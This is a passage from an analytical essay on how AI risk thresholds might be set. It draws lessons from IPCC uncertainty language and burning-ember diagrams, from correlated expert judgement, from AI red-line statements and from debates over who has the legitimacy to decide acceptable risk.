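Without printed ranges, the typical reader thought "very unlikely" meant the same as "unlikely". Awkward wording may partly explain this, because the altered sentences included double negatives such as "very unlikely that hot extremes… will not continue". But readers also misunderstood the positive terms, and a quarter thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

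The table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the ranges in the text helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's definitions, down from 53%.

Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised for the IPCC a later survey that found the same pattern. The survey had almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in every sample readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when they saw the numbers. The problem may be worse in some languages. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations varied more than British readers' and departed much further from the IPCC's definitions.

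Budescu recommends always printing the probability range beside the word, which would be easy. He would also redraw the boundaries to match ordinary usage, since most people use "very likely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does. When he and his colleagues tested redrawn boundaries on British and Australian answers, about 40% of the answers matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The case for redrawing the boundaries is weaker than the case for printing the ranges, because most answers still did not match and "very likely" would mean different things in old and new reports.

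Verma, Howgego and Padma reported in 2014 that IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the findings carefully, while N. H. Ravindranath saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the terms. But people who misunderstand a term usually do not realize it, so they have no reason to object.

### How IPCC authors use the words

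IPCC authors do not always use the terms as the guidance intends. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment. It asked them what range of probabilities best represented phrases such as "likely" with "high confidence", then checked whether each answer fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
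|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The experts chose whether to take part and could skip questions, so these percentages may not hold for all IPCC authors. The guidance may also have caused some of the mismatches. An expert who reads "likely (medium confidence)" might sensibly widen the probability range, reasoning that weaker evidence makes the probability less certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues define the two scales separately but do not explain how a confidence level should change a probability.

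Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some IPCC authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. Suppose 95% of a computer model's runs show a glacier losing half its ice, but the model is crude. One author might write "very likely, medium confidence", another might lower the term to "likely", and a third might drop the probability and write only "medium confidence". One IPCC author who worked on the 2019 report on the oceans said the team had taken the third approach for glacier projections, but not consistently.

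Scientists who wrote the 2019 reports also blamed time pressure, since most of them do IPCC work on top of their ordinary jobs. Some teams wrote their sections first and added the uncertainty terms later, so the terms were more like labels for conclusions the team had already reached.

The rule for poorly understood subjects seems especially hard to follow. The guidance tells authors to report only the evidence and agreement when both are low, without a confidence level. When the survey described such a finding, only 12% of respondents declined to give one. An AI panel would face the same temptation to give a confidence level, probably more often.

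About 81% of physical scientists reported following the guidance always or very often, compared with about half of social scientists and engineers. Some respondents thought it suited physical measurements better than human choices. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Forecasts of AI misuse depend on what criminals, companies and governments choose to do, so AI experts could raise the same objection.

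### How experts draw the burning embers

Since 2001, IPCC authors have also drawn "burning embers", coloured bars that show how a risk grows as the world warms. The bars change from white to yellow to red, and since the fifth assessment they have used purple for the highest level. The original diagram covered five "reasons for concern": threatened ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and large-scale changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

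Under the fifth assessment's definitions, a risk becomes moderate when researchers can detect harm and attribute it to climate change with at least medium confidence. It becomes high when the harm is severe and widespread, and very high when the harm is also, for example, irreversible or beyond people's ability to adapt.

In the early reports, authors chose the temperatures by discussing the literature until they agreed, and they did not document the process systematically. For the IPCC's 2019 report on climate change and land, eight of its authors followed a more formal procedure, which Zommers and colleagues describe:

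1. They reviewed more than 300 articles and put the evidence into a shared database.
2. They agreed on criteria for each level of risk. A risk counted as moderate, for instance, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people or to affect 50 to 300 million hectares.
3. Each expert privately estimated the temperatures at which the risk would become moderate, high and very high. For each change of level, they gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their reasons.
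4. They saw one another's answers without names, often went back to the literature where they differed, and could revise their estimates.
5. They discussed each change of level with a facilitator until they reached consensus.

The procedure combines elements of Delphi and SHELF. For the stability of food supplies, the experts' estimates of the temperatures at which risk becomes moderate and very high converged between the two private rounds. Their estimates of the temperature at which it becomes high barely changed, so seeing others' reasons does not always produce agreement. In the discussion, the experts had to agree on what counts as a limit to adaptation, which narrowed the range for very high risk. They also traded precision against confidence, because a narrower temperature range is more useful to policymakers but harder to be sure of.

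Writing down the criteria makes the judgements easier to check, but some of the criteria are value judgements. For example, a disaster that harmed everyone in the Maldives, about half a million people, would still fall below the million-person limit, but they would probably not consider it moderate.

The eight experts came from different regions and disciplines, but all were authors of the report. Zommers and colleagues mention no second panel that judged the same literature, so nobody knows how much the temperatures depended on these eight people. For future reports, they recommend publishing the procedure in advance and using a moderator who neither wrote the chapter nor sits on the panel. Several of them had worked on the diagrams themselves, which gave them inside knowledge but also a stake in the method.

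### Learning or unreliability?

The boundaries between risk levels have shifted substantially. Averaged across the reasons for concern, the boundary between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C above pre-industrial temperatures in the third assessment (2001) to 1.5°C in the fourth (2007). At roughly the recent pace of 0.25°C per decade, that 1.35°C difference equals more than 50 years of warming. The change was even larger for large-scale events such as ice-sheet collapse, for which authors put the start of high risk at about 5.5°C in 2001 and below 2°C in a 2018 report.

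Boundaries have continued to move since then. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) collects all the burning ember diagrams in one database and notes that several boundaries shifted by roughly 1°C between the fifth and sixth assessments. Better measurements of past warming account for less than a tenth of that shift.

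Much of the change in risk levels between reports seems to reflect new evidence. By the fifth assessment, for example, researchers had new evidence that ice sheets shrank during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was at most 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, which is a good reason to worry about ice sheets at lower temperatures. The boundaries for threatened ecosystems stayed fairly stable from one report to the next, which would be surprising if each panel were picking temperatures more or less arbitrarily.

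But the people and the definitions changed along with the evidence. Only two of the 19 authors responsible for the reasons for concern in the fourth assessment had worked on the corresponding chapter of the third. The third assessment's authors, writing in 2001, used broad temperature bands such as 2–3°C and warned against treating them as exact thresholds. In the fifth assessment, the risk from extreme weather rose at slightly higher temperatures than in the fourth, probably in part because authors now required evidence that climate change had caused the harm. Zommers and colleagues think new science explains most of the changes but acknowledge that they did not fully analyse the causes.

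Most of the large revisions lowered the temperature at which risk becomes high, which suggests that the early panels set their boundaries too high even for what they knew at the time. If a panel had made full use of its evidence, its next revision would be about as likely to go up as down, because its estimate would already account for any change it could foresee. This is only weak evidence, since there have been few assessments and one discovery can move several boundaries at once.

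An AI panel that revises a threshold every year could help show whether changes come from new evidence or from inconsistent judgment by asking some new members to judge last year's evidence and others to judge this year's. If the members who saw only last year's evidence also chose a different threshold from last year's panel, new evidence could not be the whole explanation. The test would be imperfect because nobody can entirely forget what they have learned since, but it would not require waiting for a catastrophe to show which panel was right.

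The IPCC's seventh assessment is now under way, and Marbaix and colleagues suggest several improvements. They want authors to record what each ember covers and why its colour changes as they make the judgement, because outsiders cannot recover the reasons for some existing embers from the published report. They also want the diagrams to take account of adaptation systematically and to cover every region, since the regional embers cover only about half the world. The IPCC's authors are not bound by these proposals. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC kept the 2010 uncertainty terms unchanged so that readers could compare it with the fifth.

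### Caution and omission

A panel that publishes only what its members agree on may leave out the worst possibilities. The best-known example is the fourth assessment's projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future rapid acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea, because scientists did not understand it well enough to model it. The report stated this and warned that larger rises were possible. But the top of the 2001 range was 88 centimetres, so a reader who looked only at the numbers might have thought the danger had shrunk.

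Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's search for consensus focuses attention on expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on its numerical estimates. They thought that, now the basic science was established, governments needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude. Michael Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports.

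*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in *Science*, called several of these statements misleading and disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The fourth assessment did disclose the omission, but it gave exact figures for the part the IPCC could model and only a warning in words about the rest, and people tend to remember the figures.

Later reports gave higher figures. In the 2019 report on the oceans, the upper end of the likely range for a high-emissions future was 110 centimetres by 2100, although the scenarios and dates do not match exactly. The sixth assessment separately warned that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, and labelled this "low confidence". This is a better way to handle a possibility that divides experts, because readers get both the range that most of the evidence supports and a figure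 for the higher rise outside it.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had tended to underestimate change. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint and scepticism, which leads them to hold dramatic claims to a higher standard than reassuring ones.

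The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) had made a similar argument about ice sheets. He recalled that John Mercer had warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, and that colleagues who called this alarmist seemed to gain authority. He also thought that scientists who preached caution had done better at getting research funding. This was one participant's impression, but such pressure would be hard to detect from published papers alone.

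The wording of IPCC reports is consistent with the idea that the IPCC is cautious, but does not prove it. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) reports that medium confidence and intermediate likelihoods predominate, and that no category at the top or bottom of the scales ever reached 8% of statements. In a related article in *BioScience*, Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argue that openness about uncertainty makes the IPCC's reporting conservative. But "medium confidence" is the right description when the evidence is middling, and only later events can show whether IPCC authors used it too often.

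The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its fourth assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and its claim about African crop yields was at least poorly supported. So a regulator could not correct for "least drama" by adding a fixed margin to every expert estimate. It would make more sense to ask the panel what it left out and why.

### Line-by-line approval by governments

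Before the IPCC publishes a major report, government delegates go through its Summary for Policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. The scientists check that any new wording still fits the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole.

This gives governments a say in what goes into the most widely read part of the report. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates removed graphs of emissions by countries' income level from the summary on cutting emissions. Some governments feared that others would use the graphs against them in climate negotiations. The underlying report kept the information.

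Approval can also influence a summary before delegates see it. One author of a 2019 report explained that if a summary contained many low-confidence findings, governments could fairly ask why scientists were reporting things they did not know. In the 2018 and 2019 reports, statements with low confidence or weak evidence were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries.

A catastrophe that scientists understand poorly may matter more to a government than a modest harm they understand well. Selecting well-established findings helps when space is limited, and it serves a government planning sea walls. But an AI panel that chose its findings this way could leave the risks that most need a threshold out of its summary.

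Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary that their own delegates have approved, but this approval is weak evidence that the summary is accurate. Zommers and colleagues report that researchers considered the fourth assessment's reasons for concern robust partly because they had passed three rounds of review and government approval. Expert reviewers can find scientific errors, but diplomats' approval mainly shows that they found the wording acceptable.

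The fourth assessment did not include the updated ember diagram itself. Early drafts had left a space for it, and some people involved objected that the reasons for concern relied too heavily on expert judgement. Researchers published the diagram in a journal two years later.

### The Paris goal as a threshold

In 1992, governments signed a climate treaty to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not define the word. IPCC authors have helped with the factual part of deciding what counts as dangerous. For the fourth assessment, they listed seven criteria for judging which risks matter most, including the size, timing and reversibility of the harm. They applied six and left the seventh, the importance of what is at risk, to policymakers.

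In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of keeping warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. IPCC reports informed that decision by showing that risks rise and people become less able to adapt beyond 1.5 or 2°C. But governments did not take the goal directly from an ember diagram. European environment ministers had backed a 2°C limit in 1996, five years before the first ember diagram. Governments adopted the same limit worldwide in 2010, although the fourth assessment's judgements put the average start of high risk at 1.5°C.

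Small island states campaigned for 1.5°C because rising seas threaten their existence, and the wording in the Paris Agreement was a compromise. When governments adopted the agreement, they also invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the report came out in 2018. Governments therefore chose the number before they had the most detailed assessment of it. This was reasonable, since with a better estimate of the damage at 1.5°C they would still have had to decide how much damage to accept and how to weigh the loss of an island against the cost of closing coal plants.

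The Paris goal resembles a capability threshold more than a risk threshold. It limits global temperature, a measurable quantity that experts have linked to harm, without specifying a probability or severity of harm. AI has no equivalent of global temperature. Scientists can measure recent warming to within about a tenth of a degree, and temperature changes slowly enough for governments to spend years negotiating. AI models have many capabilities that matter, and developers may need new tests for them within months.

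The goal also differs from an AI threshold because even a lasting breach would not automatically oblige any country to take action such as closing a power station. Countries set their own emissions targets, and the agreement has no penalty for missing them. In 2024, the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time in a calendar year, but this did not breach the goal, which refers to a longer average.

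## What agreement among experts shows

An IPCC summary reflects agreement negotiated in person. Experts can also agree without ever meeting, or by signing a text that somebody else wrote. People call all of these "expert consensus", but some are much stronger evidence than others.

### Three ways to agree

Experts agree independently when each answers the same question in private and the answers match. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts this way and found strong opposition to letting AI companies set thresholds on their own. Respondents in such a survey don't have to please one another, so matching answers suggest that something outside the group, such as the evidence, led them to agree.

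In a negotiation, members change a text until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. The final text shows what everyone can accept, but it may be weaker than what most members believe, as when the IPCC left the least understood part of sea-level rise out of its projected range.

The organisers of an open letter write a text and look for people to sign it. A signature shows that someone would rather support the text than not, but the list leaves out everyone who declined. If 300 people sign, the organisers may have asked 350 people or 10,000, which would suggest very different levels of support in the field.

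### From agreement to truth

The argument that people should believe what experts agree on goes roughly like this:

1. The experts are competent, so each is more likely to be right than wrong about this question.
2. They judged it independently enough that they did not just copy one another.
3. They are unlikely to share the same mistake for some other reason.
4. So the best explanation of their agreement is that they are right.

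Experts' competence matters because taking the majority view magnifies their individual tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose 101 experts independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

The experts must also be competent on the specific question. Signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Nobel laureates in economics, a historian and the actor Stephen Fry. These signatories' views on how much danger is acceptable count as much as anyone's, but their opinions are poor evidence of whether a model can help a novice make a virus.

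Experts can reach their judgments independently and still make the same mistake. For example, two virologists who have never spoken may both overrate an AI model because they relied on the same flawed benchmark.

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asked when shared knowledge, rather than luck, bias or common interests, best explains an agreement. He proposed three conditions. The experts must use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Several different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. The people who agree must come from varied social backgrounds, so that a single group's interests or prejudices are unlikely to explain the agreement.

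Agreement about AI catastrophe often fails Miller's conditions. In the 272-expert Delphi study, experts could mean very different things by "catastrophe". On biological risk, the written virology test and the laboratory trial with novices supported different conclusions. A consensus that fails the conditions may still be true, but the agreement is little evidence that it is, so a regulator has to look at the underlying evidence.

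### The cost of dependence

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. (If ρ is 0, one expert's mistake says nothing about another's. If it is 1, everyone makes the same mistake.) The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

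With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

The number is so low because each expert's error has a private part and a shared part. Averaging shrinks the private part, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other, but not the shared part. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same formula for experts who give probabilities and shows that the equivalent number of independent experts never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand to only 3.3.

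Dependence also makes a panel look better than it is. In this example, 100 experts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points:

| Correlation between errors | Worth in independent experts | Typical distance from the group's average | Error of the average, judged from that spread | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.4 points | 0.8 points | 5.5 points |
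| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 points | 0.3 points | 9.5 points |

As the correlation between experts' errors rises, the experts agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. Somebody who sees only their answers would conclude that the average had become more accurate. Analysts can measure this correlation only on questions with known answers.

In other fields, experts' errors can be highly correlated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports errors from a panel of three. One pair of experts tended to err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.68, while another pair tended to err in opposite directions (−0.63). The paper cites Wilson's *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (2017) for correlations of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the elicitation studies tested. If every pair on a panel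 of 100 had a correlation of 0.67, the panel would be about as informative as 1.5 independent experts. Real panels may do better, because correlations differ between pairs. But Wilson notes that most formulas for combining judgements assume experts are independent.

A regulator should therefore prioritize adding different kinds of expert over adding more of the same kind. Suppose the 100 experts come from two communities of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 within each community and none between them. The panel is equivalent to 6.4 independent experts, nearly twice as many as before.

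AI research seems to have communities of this sort. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants generally said their colleagues shared their views. Some at the companies said that people who believe in this path tend to leave academia for industry, and one doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Members of each group therefore have reasons to agree with one another that are unrelated to the evidence, so a panel drawn from only one group would probably overstate its certainty.

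Panels of simulated experts have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation increases as the models become more capable. Five personas played by a single model are probably closer to one independent expert than to five.

The meaning of experts' agreement can also depend on how independent they are. In one of Kahn's examples, an event starts with even odds, and two slightly overconfident experts put its probability at 70% and 80%. The combined estimate is 76% if their errors are almost perfectly correlated, but 88% if their errors are independent. The second figure is higher than either expert's own because each has supplied separate evidence. An analyst who wrongly assumed that an AI panel's errors were independent could move the estimate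 across a threshold without any new evidence.

### What a joint statement can hide

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran conferences to settle disputed medical questions. A panel heard evidence in public for about two days, wrote a statement overnight and presented it the next morning. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, who studied these conferences in several papers and in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), found that they typically met after researchers had largely settled the question. They were useful for telling doctors about an agreement but rarely produced one. Solomon also argued that combining separate judgements may work better than group discussion, which puts social pressure on participants.

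John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of science, described a case much closer to AI thresholds in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the 1950s, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation exposure was acceptable for the public. The panel recommended an average of no more than 10 roentgens to the reproductive organs by the age of 30, excluding natural background radiation. But its members disagreed widely about how much genetic damage radiation would do. They worried that they would lose their authority if they revealed this disagreement, so they presented a common position that concealed much of it.

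Agreement on a single threshold is especially likely to hide disagreement, because people can support the same number for opposite reasons. Suppose two experts both want to restrict any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test. One thinks such a model adds $300 million of harm a year and would tolerate that much. The other thinks it adds $50 million and would tolerate no more than that. If a study then puts the figure at $150 million, the first expert will want to relax the limit and the second will want to tighten it, which would surprise a regulator who saw only their joint recommendation.

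There are still serious arguments for a single public message. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, showed how industries, including tobacco, used scientific disagreement, some of it manufactured, to delay regulation. AI companies could do the same with a panel's published disagreements. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that many people wrongly expect good science to be unanimous, so full openness about disagreements may mislead them more than a simple message would. Someone who must soon decide whether to release a model also needs a single answer.

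These arguments are strongest when the disagreement would not change the decision. Climate scientists can disagree about how fast a glacier will melt and still agree that emissions should fall. In AI, the disagreement could often change the decision. For example, superforecasters and AI experts gave very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A panel that hid this gap from a regulator would be making the regulator's decision.

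A panel can also give one answer without hiding dissent. Courts, for example, issue binding judgments and publish the dissenting opinions beside them. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore argued that a panel can be more credible when a minority still disagrees but accepts the conclusion as the group's position, because this suggests that the group heard the minority's objections properly. A medical panel that publishes its voting share already discloses part of its dissent by showing how much of the panel disagreed.

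### Who agreed to what in AI

Several groups have published texts that people cite as expert consensus on AI risk. The oldest considered here is the March 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which contains five red lines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out what researchers should work on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for policymakers. The UN also now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

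| Text or body | Who chose the participants | What happens to dissent | Does it give a testable line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | The organisers, by invitation | Dissenters do not sign | Partly: it names forbidden abilities, but no tests |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | People of "significant standing" apply and the organisers vet them | Dissenters do not sign | No: it gives examples without endorsing any |
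| AI Safety Connect's joint statement, 2026 | People sign up through an open form | Dissenters do not sign | No: it leaves the threshold to governments |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | The organisers of a conference in Singapore | Contributors comment on drafts; the description of the process mentions no vote | No: it treats thresholds as a subject for research |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; a separate team writes | The writers use comments "where appropriate" | No: it makes no policy recommendations |
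| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Too new to judge | No: its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it |

The Beijing statement comes closest to a testable limit, but its terms still need numbers. For instance, it would forbid AI systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses", but it does not define "serious". Later statements from the same dialogues, in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, dealt more with institutions and ways to verify safety.

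Even the best-known line in the Beijing statement has changed as others repeated it. Under the original, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human "approval and assistance". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a version that requires only "explicit human authorization" and adds "significantly" before "improving". If a company approved a project in which a model designs and trains its successor without human help, the newer version would seem to allow the project, but the original forbids a model with that ability. Supporters of the two versions could both say that scientists agree on a red line for self-improvement while meaning different rules.

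The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* openly leave the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. That probably helped them attract more than 300 prominent signatories, because supporters did not have to accept any particular limit. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. The list is good evidence that many influential people want governments to negotiate red lines by the end of 2026, but it is not evidence of where any line should be.

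The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk, from biological weapons to children's safety, "surfaced independently" at six workshops in five countries. But they convened all six workshops, and all six areas correspond to examples on the campaign's website, which may have come from the workshops or influenced them. A better test would be to ask participants to list areas of risk privately before seeing any of the campaign's material.

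AI Safety Connect's joint statement proposes a limit on recursive self-improvement that would last only "until it can be done safely". By 28 September 2026, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. The signatories want governments to build a common, independently verified threshold from the limits that companies already set for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI set their limits at different speeds of AI progress, so a common threshold would require a choice that the statement leaves open.

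The Singapore Consensus shows that experts agree more easily on questions than on answers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" among the research priorities for biological and chemical security, and clear red lines among those for loss of control. Researchers who would set very different limits can all agree that more research on limits would help. This agreement is useful to anyone who funds research, and the report describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document.

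The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments less control than the IPCC does. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisers (the report does not name the United States among them), but the writers had full discretion over the text, so no government could block a sentence. This protects inconvenient findings, but it also means that readers cannot tell how many advisers objected to a passage. More than 100 experts contributed, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government.

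The UN panel has a stronger formal mandate. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The vote gives the panel some standing with governments, but it is not evidence that the panel's findings will be accurate.

These groups also share members and material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee and signed the *Global Call*. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang advised on the report, sit on the same steering committee and signed the *Global Call*. At least seven of the committee's 14 members signed it. The Singapore Consensus draws its research proposals partly from the *International AI Safety Report*, so a policymaker who cites both may be counting some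 judgements twice.

This is not improper, because the field is small and organisers naturally invite its leading figures. But the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest that the UN panel publish a brief on the scientific consensus about verifiable red lines. If it does, readers should know that the panel's co-chair had already signed the campaign's text.

### Why researchers divided over red lines

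Experts can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on a limit. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they were split over whether governments or developers should set red lines for it, and even supporters of red lines saw problems with them.

One problem was how to define a red line. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people fear. For example, a government could forbid any model that can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, a milestone that some participants mentioned. An auditor could test for that. But a model could pass the 40-hour mark without speeding up research much if research is limited by a shortage of computing power,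 as participants in 11 interviews thought it might be. A company could also automate most of its research with many copies of a weaker model, each doing tasks too short to violate the ban. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would more directly address what people fear, but nobody would know how to test for it. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated research, which it has rewritten several times.

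Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One researcher at a leading AI company called it "a nightmare", and some thought that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. A former company researcher summed up both sides of the case by describing a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

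Field and colleagues do not claim that their interviews show what AI researchers in general believe. They invited 182 people, chose them partly through personal networks, and used a language model to sort the interviews into positions on red lines. They told participants that a red line is a limit that should trigger "a big response", whereas the organisers of the *Global Call* define one as a prohibition that applies under any circumstances. Someone could easily support the first kind of red line and oppose the second, so the interviews and the list of signatures do not measure support for the same thing.

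Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. This would give governments better evidence without requiring anyone to define self-improvement perfectly in advance. But without a limit set beforehand, a government that received an alarming report would have to decide whether it was alarming enough to act on while the company was waiting to release its model.

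## Legitimacy: who decides how much risk is acceptable

Whoever sets an AI risk threshold needs a right to decide on behalf of the people it binds, because they never agreed to it and most will never hear of it. A patient can refuse an operation even if a guideline panel strongly recommends it, but people cannot opt out of the risk an AI threshold allows, just as they cannot opt out of an epidemic.

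### Where legitimacy comes from

A body can gain legitimacy through consent, fair procedure or good results. Millions of people can't all agree to a rule, so in a country consent comes through elected representatives whom voters can remove. A procedure is fair when the body hears the people its decision affects, publishes its reasons and allows appeals. Results matter too, and people accept an aviation regulator they never voted for partly because planes rarely crash. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called representation "input" legitimacy and results "output" legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy for procedure.

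The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives experts their strongest claim to legitimacy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its instructions than by following their own judgement. Someone who wants to avoid being poisoned does better to follow a toxicologist's limit than to guess. David Estlund replied to this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people are entitled to rule because they know better.

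I think the toxicologist's case works because everybody wants the same thing. Raz's test is much harder to pass when people want different things, and they disagree about how much danger they would accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes.

### The argument against leaving it to experts

The usual argument that experts may not set acceptable risk by themselves runs as follows:

1. A risk threshold trades harms against benefits.
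2. How to make that trade is a value judgement.
3. Knowing the facts about a risk gives nobody special authority over values.
4. So experts alone may not decide how much risk is acceptable.

The first step is hard to deny, since a limit of zero harm would forbid nearly every useful model. For the second, suppose everyone agrees a model will lead to ten extra deaths a year from crime and prevent 100 by speeding up drug research. Some people would release it because it saves a net 90 lives a year. Others would object that the ten victims get nothing in return, and learning more about the model would not resolve their disagreement.

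The third step is the weakest. Economists and ethicists study trade-offs professionally, and they can notice when a regulator spends $10 million to save a life in one programme but refuses to spend $1 million to save one in another. This shows that the regulator's choices conflict, but not which one should change.

Public opinion is also open to criticism. *Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes*, a commentary on health policy, notes that people can hold racist or misogynistic values and argues that a process committed to moral deliberation cannot accept these values just because they are popular. This is a reason to limit what a majority may decide, but not a reason to give the decision to technical experts such as virologists.

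The conclusion also applies only to experts deciding alone. A parliament could set the tolerable level of harm and ask experts which capabilities would exceed it. And sometimes any sane set of values gives the same answer, so no assembly is needed. For example, anyone with sane values would reject a slightly better search engine that carried a 10% chance of killing everyone.

### Values inside the factual findings

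The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists cannot just report the facts, which complicates the division of labour between experts and those who decide how much risk is acceptable. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

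The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that wrongly calling a model dangerous costs $10 million in delay, and wrongly calling it safe costs $990 million in damage. Calling it dangerous has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of danger exceeds

10 / (10 + 990) = 1%

If both mistakes cost $10 million, the threshold is 50%. An evaluator who thinks the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous should raise the alarm in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

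Rudner argued that an evaluator who just reports "5%" and lets somebody else act on it has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5%. Heather Douglas made the problem more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and came to different conclusions about the tumours. Before anybody calculates a probability, someone has to decide whether to call borderline slides cancerous, which produces more false alarms, or healthy, which misses more real dangers.

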